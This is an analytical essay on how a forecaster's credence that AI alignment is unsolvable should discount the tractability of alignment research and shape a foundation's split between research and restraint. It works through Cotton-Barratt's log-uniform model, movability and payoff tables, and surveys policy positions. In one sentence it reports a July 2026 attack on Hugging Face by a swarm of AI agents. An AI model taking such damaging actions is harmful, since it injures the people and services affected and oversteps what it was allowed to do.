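The forecaster puts the probability that alignment is unsolvable at 12.9% and now needs to know how much this lowers the tractability of alignment research. Owen Cotton-Barratt, then a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, gave a rule for this in 2014, in the discussion below the Global Priorities Project's *How to treat problems of unknown difficulty*. If a problem is solvable with probability p, working on it is worth p times what it would be worth if we were sure it was solvable.

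A reader asked Cotton-Barratt how long he would expect to practise a levitation spell from *Harry Potter* before it worked. Cotton-Barratt replied that his estimates assumed the goal was possible, and that anyone who doubted this should multiply by p.

The rule works because research can't find a solution that doesn't exist. If V is the value of the work when a solution exists, the expected value is p × V + (1 − p) × 0, or pV. The forecaster's p is 87.1%, so she should keep 87.1% of the value she would give the research if she were certain a solution existed. The rule covers only the value of finding a solution, so she has to add any benefit from failed research separately.

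### A model for problems of unknown difficulty

She still needs to estimate how likely more work is to succeed if a solution exists. In Cotton-Barratt's model, each problem has a difficulty D, the total amount of work needed to solve it. People have no part of the solution until their total work reaches D, and then they have all of it.

We often don't know D even to the nearest factor of ten. Cotton-Barratt suggests that we are this ignorant if no tenfold range has more than about a 30% chance of containing D. He then assumes that D lies between a lower limit x and an upper limit y, and that every doubling of total effort between them is equally likely to be the one that solves the problem. This is called a log-uniform distribution, because it is flat on a scale where 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 are equally far apart. The chance of success by the time total effort reaches z is

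ln(z/x) / ln(y/x),

where ln is the natural logarithm.

Suppose the forecaster thinks the easiest plausible solution would take 1,000 person-years and the hardest would take 10 million, about three times what rocketry had taken by the end of Apollo. Then y/x is 10,000, which spans four tenfold ranges. Each range has a 25% chance of containing D, which is within Cotton-Barratt's 30%. She assumes researchers have done about 10,000 person-years of work so far, so z = 10x and they have covered one of the four ranges. This gives the 25% chance of past success that she used in her earlier calculation.

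They haven't found a solution, so D must be above 10,000 person-years. Three tenfold ranges remain, and y/z is 1,000. If alignment is solvable, the chance that the next doubling succeeds is

ln 2 / ln 1,000 = 0.693 / 6.908 = 10.0%.

We can check this without logarithms. Multiplying something by 1,000 takes about ten doublings, and each of the ten is equally likely to be the one that works.

Multiplying 10.0% by 87.1% gives 8.7%. Of the 1,000 equally likely cases used earlier, 775 remain after the failures so far, and alignment is solvable in 675 of them. The next doubling succeeds in 10.0% of those 675, or about 68 cases, which is 8.7% of 775.

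The table repeats the calculation for other starting credences.

| Credence in unsolvability from the arguments alone | After past failure | Chance that the next doubling succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 10.0% |
| 10% | 12.9% | 8.7% |
| 50% | 57.1% | 4.3% |
| 90% | 92.3% | 0.8% |
| 99% | 99.2% | 0.08% |

Raising the probability of unsolvability from zero to 10% lowers tractability by about an eighth, while raising it from 90% to 99% lowers tractability by a factor of ten. The forecaster's final probabilities ranged from 2% to 34%. If she keeps her estimate of 10.0% for the solvable case, tractability is 9.8% at a probability of 2% and 6.6% at 34%. The errors in her other estimates are probably much larger than this difference.

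Suppose she ignores impossibility at first and finds that alignment research is r times as cost-effective as her second-best option. Allowing for impossibility reverses the ranking only if her credence in unsolvability is above 1 − 1/r. This threshold is 33% if r is 1.5, 67% if r is 3, and 90% if r is 10. With her credence of 12.9%, the ranking reverses only if r is below about 1.15.

The model also gives the chance that a small amount of extra work succeeds, roughly 1/(z × ln(y/z)) per person-year. With her figures, one more person-year has about a 1 in 69,000 chance of completing a solution if one exists, and about 1 in 79,000 overall. The extra work mostly brings a later solution forward rather than completing one immediately. Cotton-Barratt points out that we can be nearly certain an extra $100 spent on fusion today won't produce a working reactor today. If researchers are doing 5,000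 person-years of work a year when they finally succeed, one more person-year now makes the solution arrive about two hours earlier. That is worth very little on its own, but the deadline claim depends on whether many such contributions add up to enough time.

### Why impossibility matters more than difficulty

In a follow-up essay, Cotton-Barratt writes tractability as

θ × p / ln(y/z).

Here p is the chance of eventual success. It is close to zero for a perpetual motion machine, so tractability is too. The factor θ can also be close to zero, for problems that people could solve one day but not soon, such as sending people to other stars. For alignment, p falls if the construction claim becomes more likely, and θ falls if no amount of near-term work could be enough.

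The remaining part, 1/ln(y/z), depends on how hard the problem might be, but it changes little. If the hardest plausible solution would take 10 billion person-years instead of 10 million, the next doubling has a 5.0% chance of success instead of 10.0%. Making the upper limit a thousand times larger therefore only halves tractability. Cotton-Barratt thinks this part will rarely change the answer by more than a factor of about ten.

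His own example is nuclear fusion. He supposes that the world spends $5 billion a year on it, that a solution would be worth $1,000 billion a year, and that there is a 50% chance of success by the time people have spent 100 times as much as they have so far. The benefit per dollar is then

(1,000 / 5) × 0.5 / ln 100 = about $22.

If the chance of success were 5%, the benefit would be only $2.20. But if a 50% chance of success required 10,000 times as much spending instead of 100 times, the benefit would still be about $11.

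Thomas Kwa made a similar argument in 2022, in *Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range (under certain assumptions)*. His baseline is a problem with a 10% chance of being solved by one doubling of resources. (The forecaster's 10.0% matches this by coincidence.) A problem ten times less tractable would need ten doublings, or about 1,000 times the resources, to have the same 10% chance. Kwa thinks most problems that can be solved in theory are at least that tractable. For example, he thinks 1,000 times the resources would give humanity a much better than 10% chance of starting a Mars colony or proving the Riemann hypothesis. A problem ten times more tractable than the baseline would almost certainly be solved by one doubling, and large, neglected problems are rarely that easy. So most problems that people seriously consider should have between a 1% and a 100% chance of being solved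 by one doubling.

In Cotton-Barratt's model, difficulty alone could hardly put alignment at the bottom of Kwa's range. A 1% chance of success per doubling of work would mean that 100 doublings remained, so the hardest plausible solution would take about 10^30 times as much work as people have done so far. A 90% credence that alignment is unsolvable has the same effect on tractability.

Kwa makes an exception for problems that may be unsolvable in theory. Nobody researches teleportation, for example, because the laws of physics might forbid it. He makes another for problems nobody has a plan for attacking. Even if physics allows teleportation, a researcher today wouldn't know where to begin. He quotes the mathematician Richard Hamming, who recalled that nobody at Bell Labs worked on time travel, teleportation or antigravity, although success would have guaranteed a Nobel Prize.

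It's less clear whether alignment belongs with these exceptions. One commenter pointed out that MIRI saw no promising way to attack the core of the problem. Another thought that a school student who had already spent 100 hours on a maths problem and tried everything they knew might easily have less than a 1% chance of solving it in the next 100. Another participant replied that they were less sure this applied to a whole research field, which can keep learning new methods. Someone who thinks alignment researchers have run out of ideas should therefore give the next doubling of effort much less than a 10% chance of success, even if they are certain that a solution exists.

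Kwa also assumes that each doubling solves about the same share of a problem. He cites some evidence from mathematics, where mathematicians have proved a roughly constant percentage of open conjectures each year while their number grew exponentially. Cotton-Barratt replied that the assumption is mainly for people who know nothing about how a problem is structured. When COVID appeared, nobody had spent anything on a vaccine for it, but going from $1 million to $2 million clearly wouldn't make and distribute billions of doses, while going from $100 billion to $200 billion might have. If alignment needs something expensive, such as long experiments on very large models, the early doublings could achieve just as little.

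### What more failure would do

In Cotton-Barratt's model, continued failure can, oddly, raise both the probability that a problem is unsolvable and the chance that the next doubling of effort solves it. Suppose total effort reaches 1 million person-years without a solution. The forecaster's credence in unsolvability would rise to about 31%, but the chance that the next doubling succeeds would also rise, from 8.7% to about 21%. This happens because she has assumed that no solution takes more than 10 million person-years, so any solution that exists must take between 1 million and 10 million.

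She could avoid this by using a distribution with no upper limit. Cotton-Barratt describes one, the Pareto distribution, in which the next unit of work has an α/z chance of success, where α is a constant. If α is 0.15 and the problem is solvable, each doubling has a 9.9% chance of success, however many earlier doublings have failed. When she combines this with her original 10% credence from the arguments, the overall chance for the next doubling is 8.5% now and 7.5% after a million person-years.

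The two models give similar results for the next doubling but different results much later. Cotton-Barratt offers the log-uniform distribution only as a local approximation, so the forecaster can use it for the next doubling or two, but not to argue that decades of failure would make alignment research a better bet.

*Solving Problems of Unknown Difficulty* (2026) presents an economic model of a similar search, in which someone tries several approaches to a problem without knowing how hard it is. If an approach hasn't worked, it may be bad, or it may be good but slow because the problem is hard. The second explanation becomes more likely when other approaches fail too, so it can make sense to return to an approach that seemed hopeless. If the difficulty were known, nobody in the model would ever go back. In alignment, the failure of one method is therefore evidence about the others, and a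 method that people gave up on in the 2010s may deserve another try.

In *Never-ending Search for Innovation* (2024), the best policy can be to keep searching forever with less and less effort. An outside observer may conclude that the search has gone on too long, even though the searcher has already accounted for the failures by reducing effort. Funders who must either fund a whole programme or close it don't have this option, but most can reduce a grant.

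### When the outcome may already be settled

So far, the forecaster has measured difficulty by how much work a solution takes. She could instead start from the chance that things will turn out well and ask how easily anyone can change that chance. Forethought's *Is Flourishing Predetermined?* (2026), by Fin Moorhouse with a formal model by Carlo Leonardo Attubato, takes this approach to whether humanity will have a mostly great future if it survives.

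Moorhouse introduces the idea with a city council vote. A campaigner thinks a bill has a 50% chance of passing. If the councillors are undecided, a good argument could easily change the result. But if they will all follow the mayor, who has already made a decision the campaigner doesn't know, lobbying them is almost useless, even though the campaigner's probability is still 50%.

In the model, an outcome has an objective chance p, which we may not know. A unit of effort shifts the log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), by a fixed amount α. The resulting gain in probability, which Forethought calls movability, is

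α × p(1 − p).

This is greatest when p is 50% and falls to zero as p approaches 0 or 1. If we don't know p, we have to average p(1 − p) over the values it might have. Let m be the mean of p. The average of p² is m² plus the variance, which measures how widely p is spread around its mean, so the average of p(1 − p) is

m − (m² + variance) = m(1 − m) − variance.

For a given mean probability of success, we have less influence the more our uncertainty is split between "almost certain to succeed" and "almost certain to fail".

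The forecaster thinks there is a 50% chance that people will solve alignment in time. If she were sure that the objective chance, p, was 50%, expected movability would be 0.5 × 0.5 × α = 0.250α. If instead there is a 10% chance that alignment is impossible, and p has a single value otherwise, that value must be 55.6% to keep the mean at 50%. The variance of p is then 0.028, so expected movability falls to 0.222α, a reduction of about 11%.

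| What she believes about the objective chance | Mean | Expected movability (× α) |
|---|---|---|
| It is 50% | 50% | 0.250 |
| 10% chance that it is zero, 90% that it is 55.6% | 50% | 0.222 |
| 10% chance that it is zero, 40% that it is 10%, 50% that it is 92% | 50% | 0.073 |
| 50% chance that it is zero, 50% that it is 100% | 50% | 0 |

The second row agrees with Cotton-Barratt's rule. If she knew that alignment was possible and had a 55.6% chance of success, movability would be 0.556 × 0.444 = 0.247, and 90% of that is 0.222. The reduction is 11% rather than 10% only because the first row starts from a different chance of success.

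The third row has the same 10% chance of impossibility as the second, but only a third of the movability. Almost all of the extra loss comes from the solvable cases, where the outcome is now nearly settled one way or the other. So if she worries that her money won't make a difference, she should look at least as closely at how her 90 solvable cases divide as at the 10 unsolvable ones.

Forethought finds that allowing for this kind of uncertainty reduces the expected movability of a great future by about 60% under Moorhouse's best guess at the distribution. Moorhouse finds this reduction surprisingly small, given how predetermined the outcome looks in that distribution, and thinks even a factor of two is "small change" when we are so uncertain.

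The model is less useful for comparing alignment with very different problems, because α varies enormously between problems and nobody knows its value for alignment. The formula also assumes that α doesn't depend on p. If alignment is hard because few people work on it, a unit of effort might shift the log-odds more in hard cases than in easy ones, and the formula would then underestimate movability.

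Movability also can't replace tractability in the importance, tractability and neglectedness framework. Raising the chance of success from 98% to 99% removes half of the remaining risk, and so does raising it from 80% to 90%. If both take the same percentage increase in effort, they count as equally tractable, even though the second raises the probability ten times as much.

### Errors in applying the discount

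The easiest mistake is to count the chance of impossibility twice. Suppose an adviser tells the forecaster that the next doubling has an 8.7% chance of success, and that figure already allows for the 12.9% chance that alignment is impossible. If she multiplies by 87.1% again, she gets 7.6%, which is only slightly too low. But for someone who started with a 90% credence in impossibility, the same mistake would cut the estimate from 0.8% to 0.06%, which is thirteen times too low.

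Cotton-Barratt's formula makes this mistake easy because its p is the overall chance of success by the time effort reaches y. In the fusion example, the 50% already includes the possibility that practical fusion can't be done. The same mistake can happen with Kwa's range if someone puts alignment near the bottom because it might be impossible, then discounts it again for that reason. According to Effective Altruism Concepts' *importance neglectedness tractability*, Robert Wiblin has argued that the vague boundaries between the three factors lead to double counting more generally. A funder might, for example, lower both importance and tractability because "there may be no solution". To check for this, the forecaster can ask the adviser, "If you knew that a solution existed, what chance would you give the next doubling?" If the answer is higher than the original estimate, that estimate already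 includes some chance of impossibility, and discounting it would count that chance twice.

Another mistake is to use a single best guess for difficulty. The midpoint of the forecaster's remaining range, on a logarithmic scale, is about 316,000 person-years. If she treated that as the true difficulty, she would wrongly conclude that the next doubling of research, to 20,000 person-years, was certain to fail, and that if the world was going to do 300,000 person-years of work anyway, another 30,000 would be certain to make the difference. In her full model, the chance that the difficulty lies between 300,000 and 330,000 person-years is only 1.4% if alignment is solvable, and 1.2% overall.

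Multiplying averages causes a different problem. Suppose a coin toss decides which of two puzzles goes in a box. One pays $1,000, but you have only a 0.1% chance of solving it within an hour. The other pays $1, and you have a 99% chance. An hour's work is worth just under $1 on average. Multiplying the average prize of $500.50 by the average chance of success, about 50%, gives about $248, which is far too high because the puzzle with the large prize is the one you almost certainly can't solve.

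Importance and tractability could be linked in this way for alignment. Say there is a 50% chance that alignment is fairly easy. Another doubling then has a 19% chance of solving it, but companies would probably solve it anyway, so success is worth only 100 units. Otherwise, alignment is hard, a doubling has a 1% chance of solving it, and success is worth 1,900 units. Multiplying the average chance of 10% by the average value of 1,000 units gives 100 units, but the correct expected value is 0.5 × 19% × 100 + 0.5 × 1% × 1,900 = 19 units.

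If the world is in more danger when alignment is unsolvable, an average over all cases overstates how much a solution is worth. Suppose preventing the catastrophe would be worth 2,000 units in the unsolvable cases and 1,000 in the solvable ones. The average is 1,129, but research can prevent the catastrophe only in the cases worth 1,000. The forecaster should therefore estimate importance on the assumption that a solution exists, and only then discount it by multiplying by p.

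She also has to use the same definition of a solution throughout. Suppose a lenient solution, a useful superhuman system with less than a 1% chance of catastrophe, is worth 1,000 units. A strict one that shares all our values and stays safe forever might be worth 10,000, but she might think it 95% likely to be impossible. Even if a doubling had the same 10.0% chance of success in both cases, assuming a solution existed, the research would be worth 87 units by the lenient definition and 50 by the strict one. Combining the strict definition's value with the lenient definition's probability would wrongly give 870.

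Finally, these calculations assume a doubling of all the work ever done, which is much more than doubling this year's work. If research has been growing by 20% a year, the latest year accounts for about a sixth of the total. Doubling that year's work has about a 1.9% chance of producing a solution, compared with 8.7% for doubling the total.

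## Choosing what to fund when alignment may be unsolvable

The forecaster's 12.9% lowers the value of looking for a solution to alignment, but not the value of reducing AI risk in other ways. If nobody can make a superhuman system safe, restraint matters more, by which we mean work to prevent anyone from building one, to restrict what powerful systems can do, and to ensure that society could recover from a disaster.

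She now has to advise the foundation on how to give away $10 million. The table shows illustrative payoffs, in units of good, for spending the whole sum on one kind of work.

| | Alignment is solvable | Alignment is unsolvable |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment research | 10 | 1 |
| Restraint | 4 | 8 |

Research is worth 1 in the unsolvable case because it could still make weaker systems safer and document failures. Restraint is worth 4 in the solvable case because a careless company could build an unsafe system before anyone finds the solution.

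If u is the probability that alignment is unsolvable, research is worth 10 − 9u on average and restraint is worth 4 + 4u. The two are equal when u is 6/13, or about 46%. At 12.9%, research is worth 8.84 and restraint 4.52. Even at 34%, the top of her range, research is worth more, at 6.94 compared with 5.36.

### How the payoffs could change

Restraint is worth more if it gives researchers time to find a solution. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026) that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk if developers used it to advance alignment. He thinks slowing down made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about dangerous behaviour.

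If restraint is worth 9 rather than 4 when alignment is solvable, the break-even point falls from 46% to 12.5%, and the forecaster should narrowly prefer restraint. But restraint is worth that much only if someone else funds alignment research during the delay.

Partial alignment could also be worth more than the table shows. Even if nobody can align a superhuman system, research might produce reliable weaker systems that help doctors and engineers. If that raises the payoff for research in the unsolvable case from 1 to 5, the break-even point rises to 67%. The payoff could also be negative, because a company might see the success of weaker systems and decide it was safe to build a stronger one. A payoff of −5 would lower the break-even point to 32%.

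Restraint also has to be achievable. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump rejected Amodei's call for a slowdown and that Beijing dismissed it as a "Cold War playbook". If opposition like this halves both payoffs from restraint, the break-even point rises to 73%.

The foundation can split its money between research and restraint. The first grants to neglected work usually do more good than later ones, because funders take the best opportunities first. Suppose the table's payoffs describe the first million dollars for each kind of work, and each further million is worth 10% less than the one before. At a credence of 12.9%, the foundation should give $8 million to research and $2 million to restraint. Research should get $9 million at 2% and $6 million at 34%, with the rest going to restraint, so the allocation changes by only $3 million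 across her whole range of credences.

Neglectedness can matter just as much. If so few people fund restraint that its first million is worth twice as much in both cases, the foundation should give $5 million to each, even though her credence is still 12.9%.

### Paying to find out

If the forecaster could learn whether alignment is solvable before advising the foundation, she would recommend research if it is and restraint if it isn't. On average this would be worth 0.871 × 10 + 0.129 × 8 = 9.74, which is 0.90 more than the 8.84 expected without the answer. If good done is proportional to money spent, the foundation could pay up to about $930,000 of its $10 million for a definitive answer.

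The answer would be worth 3.2 to someone at the break-even point, but only 0.6 to someone who puts a 90% probability on alignment being unsolvable, because that person would probably be right to choose restraint anyway.

No research programme is certain to find an answer. Suppose one has a 10% chance of finding a convincing proof if alignment is unsolvable, and never produces a false one. That programme would be worth 0.09 to the foundation, or about $100,000. But other funders could use the proof too. If funders with a combined $200 million shared her figures and would all act on the proof, the programme would be worth about $2 million to them in total.

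Weaker evidence can be worth nothing for an all-or-nothing choice. A study might report "hopeless" 80% of the time if alignment is unsolvable and 30% of the time if it is solvable. That result would raise her credence that alignment is unsolvable to only 28%, so she would choose research whatever the study found. If the 30% were instead 5%, the same result would raise her credence to 70% and she would switch. The study would then be worth 0.46, about half as much as a certain answer.

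### The atmosphere calculation

Before the first nuclear test, scientists on the Manhattan Project calculated that the explosion wouldn't ignite the atmosphere. *If we had known the atmosphere would ignite* imagines that the calculation had shown it would. People could then have secured the world's uranium, watched for enrichment plants and punished anyone who built one. The paper also imagines a world with the same danger where nobody does the calculation, and the first test kills everyone.

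The post suggests that proving alignment impossible would have a similar effect, by making it much easier to regulate companies and influence governments. It proposes a prize of perhaps $10 million for such a proof. The prize would cost little if nobody won it, and the expected payout is about $129,000, given the forecaster's 12.9% probability that alignment is unsolvable and a 10% chance of a proof if it is.

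Readers wanted the prize to also reward a proof that alignment is possible. The post's author agreed, though such a proof might make people feel safe too early. The author also expected agreeing on definitions to be harder than raising the money. The forecaster should check those definitions carefully, because the proof the author had in mind would settle only the guarantee claim and give her little reason to move money away from research.

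One reader doubted that a proof would change much, because it would rely on assumptions about subjects such as superintelligence, and sceptics could call those assumptions science fiction. He imagined a chief executive telling a senator that one assumption didn't apply to the company's system and that another was pure fantasy. The author accepted the objection and planned to work backwards from that conversation when revising the proposal.

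The imagined executive might be right, because most of the impossibility arguments examined earlier have a premise that developers can avoid. A proof would be more useful if it listed its premises and showed what a developer would have to give up to avoid each one. Another reader suspected that any proof would apply only to particular designs, like a ban on atom bombs that still allowed hydrogen bombs. Funders could still use such a proof to decide which designs to stop funding.

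The same sceptical reader argued that solvability hardly matters for policy, because either way nobody should build a superhuman system until someone has solved alignment. This is a good rule for developers, but funders still have to decide whether to pay for the search for a solution.

A proof might also have less political influence than its supporters hope. In the discussion of *What would we do if alignment were futile?*, a reader argued that governments rarely act on careful reasoning and would need a shock. The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face by a swarm of OpenAI's agents supports this, since Amodei gives it as one of two reasons for his call to slow down. The forecaster should therefore value research on solvability mostly for its effect on funders and researchers.

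### Why people favour different policies

MIRI wants the world to stop developing smarter-than-human AI until somebody has solved alignment. *The Problem* (2024) says MIRI's researchers expect an unprecedented catastrophe if anyone develops such AI this decade. According to Mint's *Why AI safety expert Nate Soares stopped saving for retirement*, Soares, MIRI's president, puts the chance of human extinction from AI within ten years above 50%. He would halt the training of general-purpose systems but continue with narrower ones, such as AI for cancer research.

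Soares worked on the technical problem for about a decade before deciding that the solution was political. He told Exame, in *'Se eu estiver certo, não haverá sobreviventes'* (2026), that the United States and China should treat advanced chips like fissile material, with known locations and international monitoring. Training a leading model takes tens or hundreds of thousands of these chips, so he thinks an agreement between the two countries would be enough.

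MIRI and the forecaster disagree mostly about payoffs. Yudkowsky thinks alignment is possible in principle, so he might give the construction claim a lower probability than she does. But if research will almost certainly finish too late, its payoff in the solvable case might be only 3, while the payoff of a halt might be 9. A halt would then be the better choice even for someone certain that a solution exists.

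*What would we do if alignment were futile?* shows how much the choice of claim affects what to fund. The post, which its author no longer endorses, assumes that nobody will solve alignment before the first artificial general intelligence arrives. This is close to the deadline claim, so the post recommends more research as well as delay. Its author guesses that the world spends $100 million a year on alignment research and that progress grows with the square root of spending. On those guesses, five years at $2 billion a year would produce as much progress as 22 years at current spending. If the construction claim were true, the extra money would not bring a solution closer.

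Yampolskiy and Ellen think alignment is probably unsolvable, at least by their stricter standards, so they oppose building such systems at all. A reader of the same post reports that Yampolskiy said a proof of impossibility would be highly valuable. If such a proof appeared, that reader would put more money into banning self-improving AI and into ways of surviving alongside unaligned systems, such as underground bunkers.

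Großmann wants society to invest in resilience now. This makes sense if, as he argues, nobody can foresee every way AI will cause harm. Backups, emergency food stocks and faster vaccine production would be useful whether or not alignment is solvable. If resilience alone were worth 7 in both cases, it would be the best single choice for anyone whose credence in unsolvability was between 33% and 75%. At 12.9%, research would still be better. Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum say, less specifically, that if nobody can predict what very intelligent systems will do, we have to rethink AI safety and its relation to politics.

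The AI lab leaders who asked for a slower pace in 2026 want to keep building. Amodei's September plan has three steps: outside evaluators working inside each company, coordination among companies in democracies, and coordination with authoritarian governments. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, agreed that "we need to pace the frontier", according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. Elon Musk also supported the call, but Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that he thought research itself was unlikely to slow, though companies could withhold new capabilities from the public.

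In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei called a stop or pause "both infeasible and undesirable". He gave three reasons: authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, AI will bring great benefits, and he believes people can build it safely. He wrote that "if we ever came to believe differently" about safety, "we would stop". The first two reasons are about payoffs, and the third is about probability. If the first two lower the value of restraint in the solvable case from 4 to 2, the break-even point rises only to 53%, so someone with those payoffs should still switch if convinced that alignment is unsolvable. Amodei doesn't say how convinced he would have to be.

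Anthropic's slowdown is modest so far. La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo* reports that the company delayed training its next leading model by at least six weeks and adopted an experimental 14-day wait before using a new model to research the next one's capabilities. Amodei argued that slowing down by one or two years would help greatly, and six weeks is about a ninth of one year.

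Critics attack the plan for different reasons. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, says that Amodei has to believe careful work and moderate caution can make the risk acceptable, but that Amodei asserts this without arguing for it. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, doubts that the industry should regulate itself, and points out that Anthropic is winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. A funder could share Amodei's probabilities and still prefer to fund independent regulators.

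Andrea Miotti, who runs the non-profit ControlAI, wants governments to prohibit superintelligence worldwide. In *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it*, he claims that slowing down would not reduce the threat. That is true if alignment is unsolvable or if nobody uses the extra time well, but not in the 40 of the forecaster's original 100 cases where a solution exists but would otherwise come too late. Miotti also defines superintelligence as something "no human can control", so his conclusion partly follows from his definition, as Rudnick's did.

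### When to estimate again

To move from 12.9% to the 46% break-even point, the forecaster would need evidence that is about six times as likely if alignment is unsolvable as if it is solvable. She can save time by deciding in advance which events might be that informative, and which should change her payoffs instead.

| Event | What she should revise |
|---|---|
| Independent experts confirm a proof that no method works, and its premises fit real systems | Construction claim, sharply up |
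| Somebody proves only that certainty is impossible | Guarantee claim, up |
| Researchers give a well-supported guarantee for a useful superhuman system | Construction claim, sharply down |
| Methods for finding hidden goals keep working as models become more capable | Construction claim, down |
| Different methods all start to fail at about the same level of capability | Construction claim, up |
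| Total research passes 100,000 person-years without a solution | Construction claim, up to about 18% |
| AI agents cause serious damage | Deadline claim, and the payoff for restraint |
| The United States and China agree to monitor chips | The payoff for restraint |

The 18% comes from her log-uniform model, in which that much work would have had a 50% chance of finding a solution if one existed. AI systems doing research could complete that work much sooner than she expects, since they could do the equivalent of tens of thousands of person-years in a single year. She should count only work that tries something new, because a million copies of a model repeating the same failed idea would give her little more evidence than one copy.

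The foundation should also agree on its break-even point before any of these events happens. By the time one does, the foundation may employ alignment researchers and have long-standing grantees, who would have an interest in arguing for a higher break-even point.
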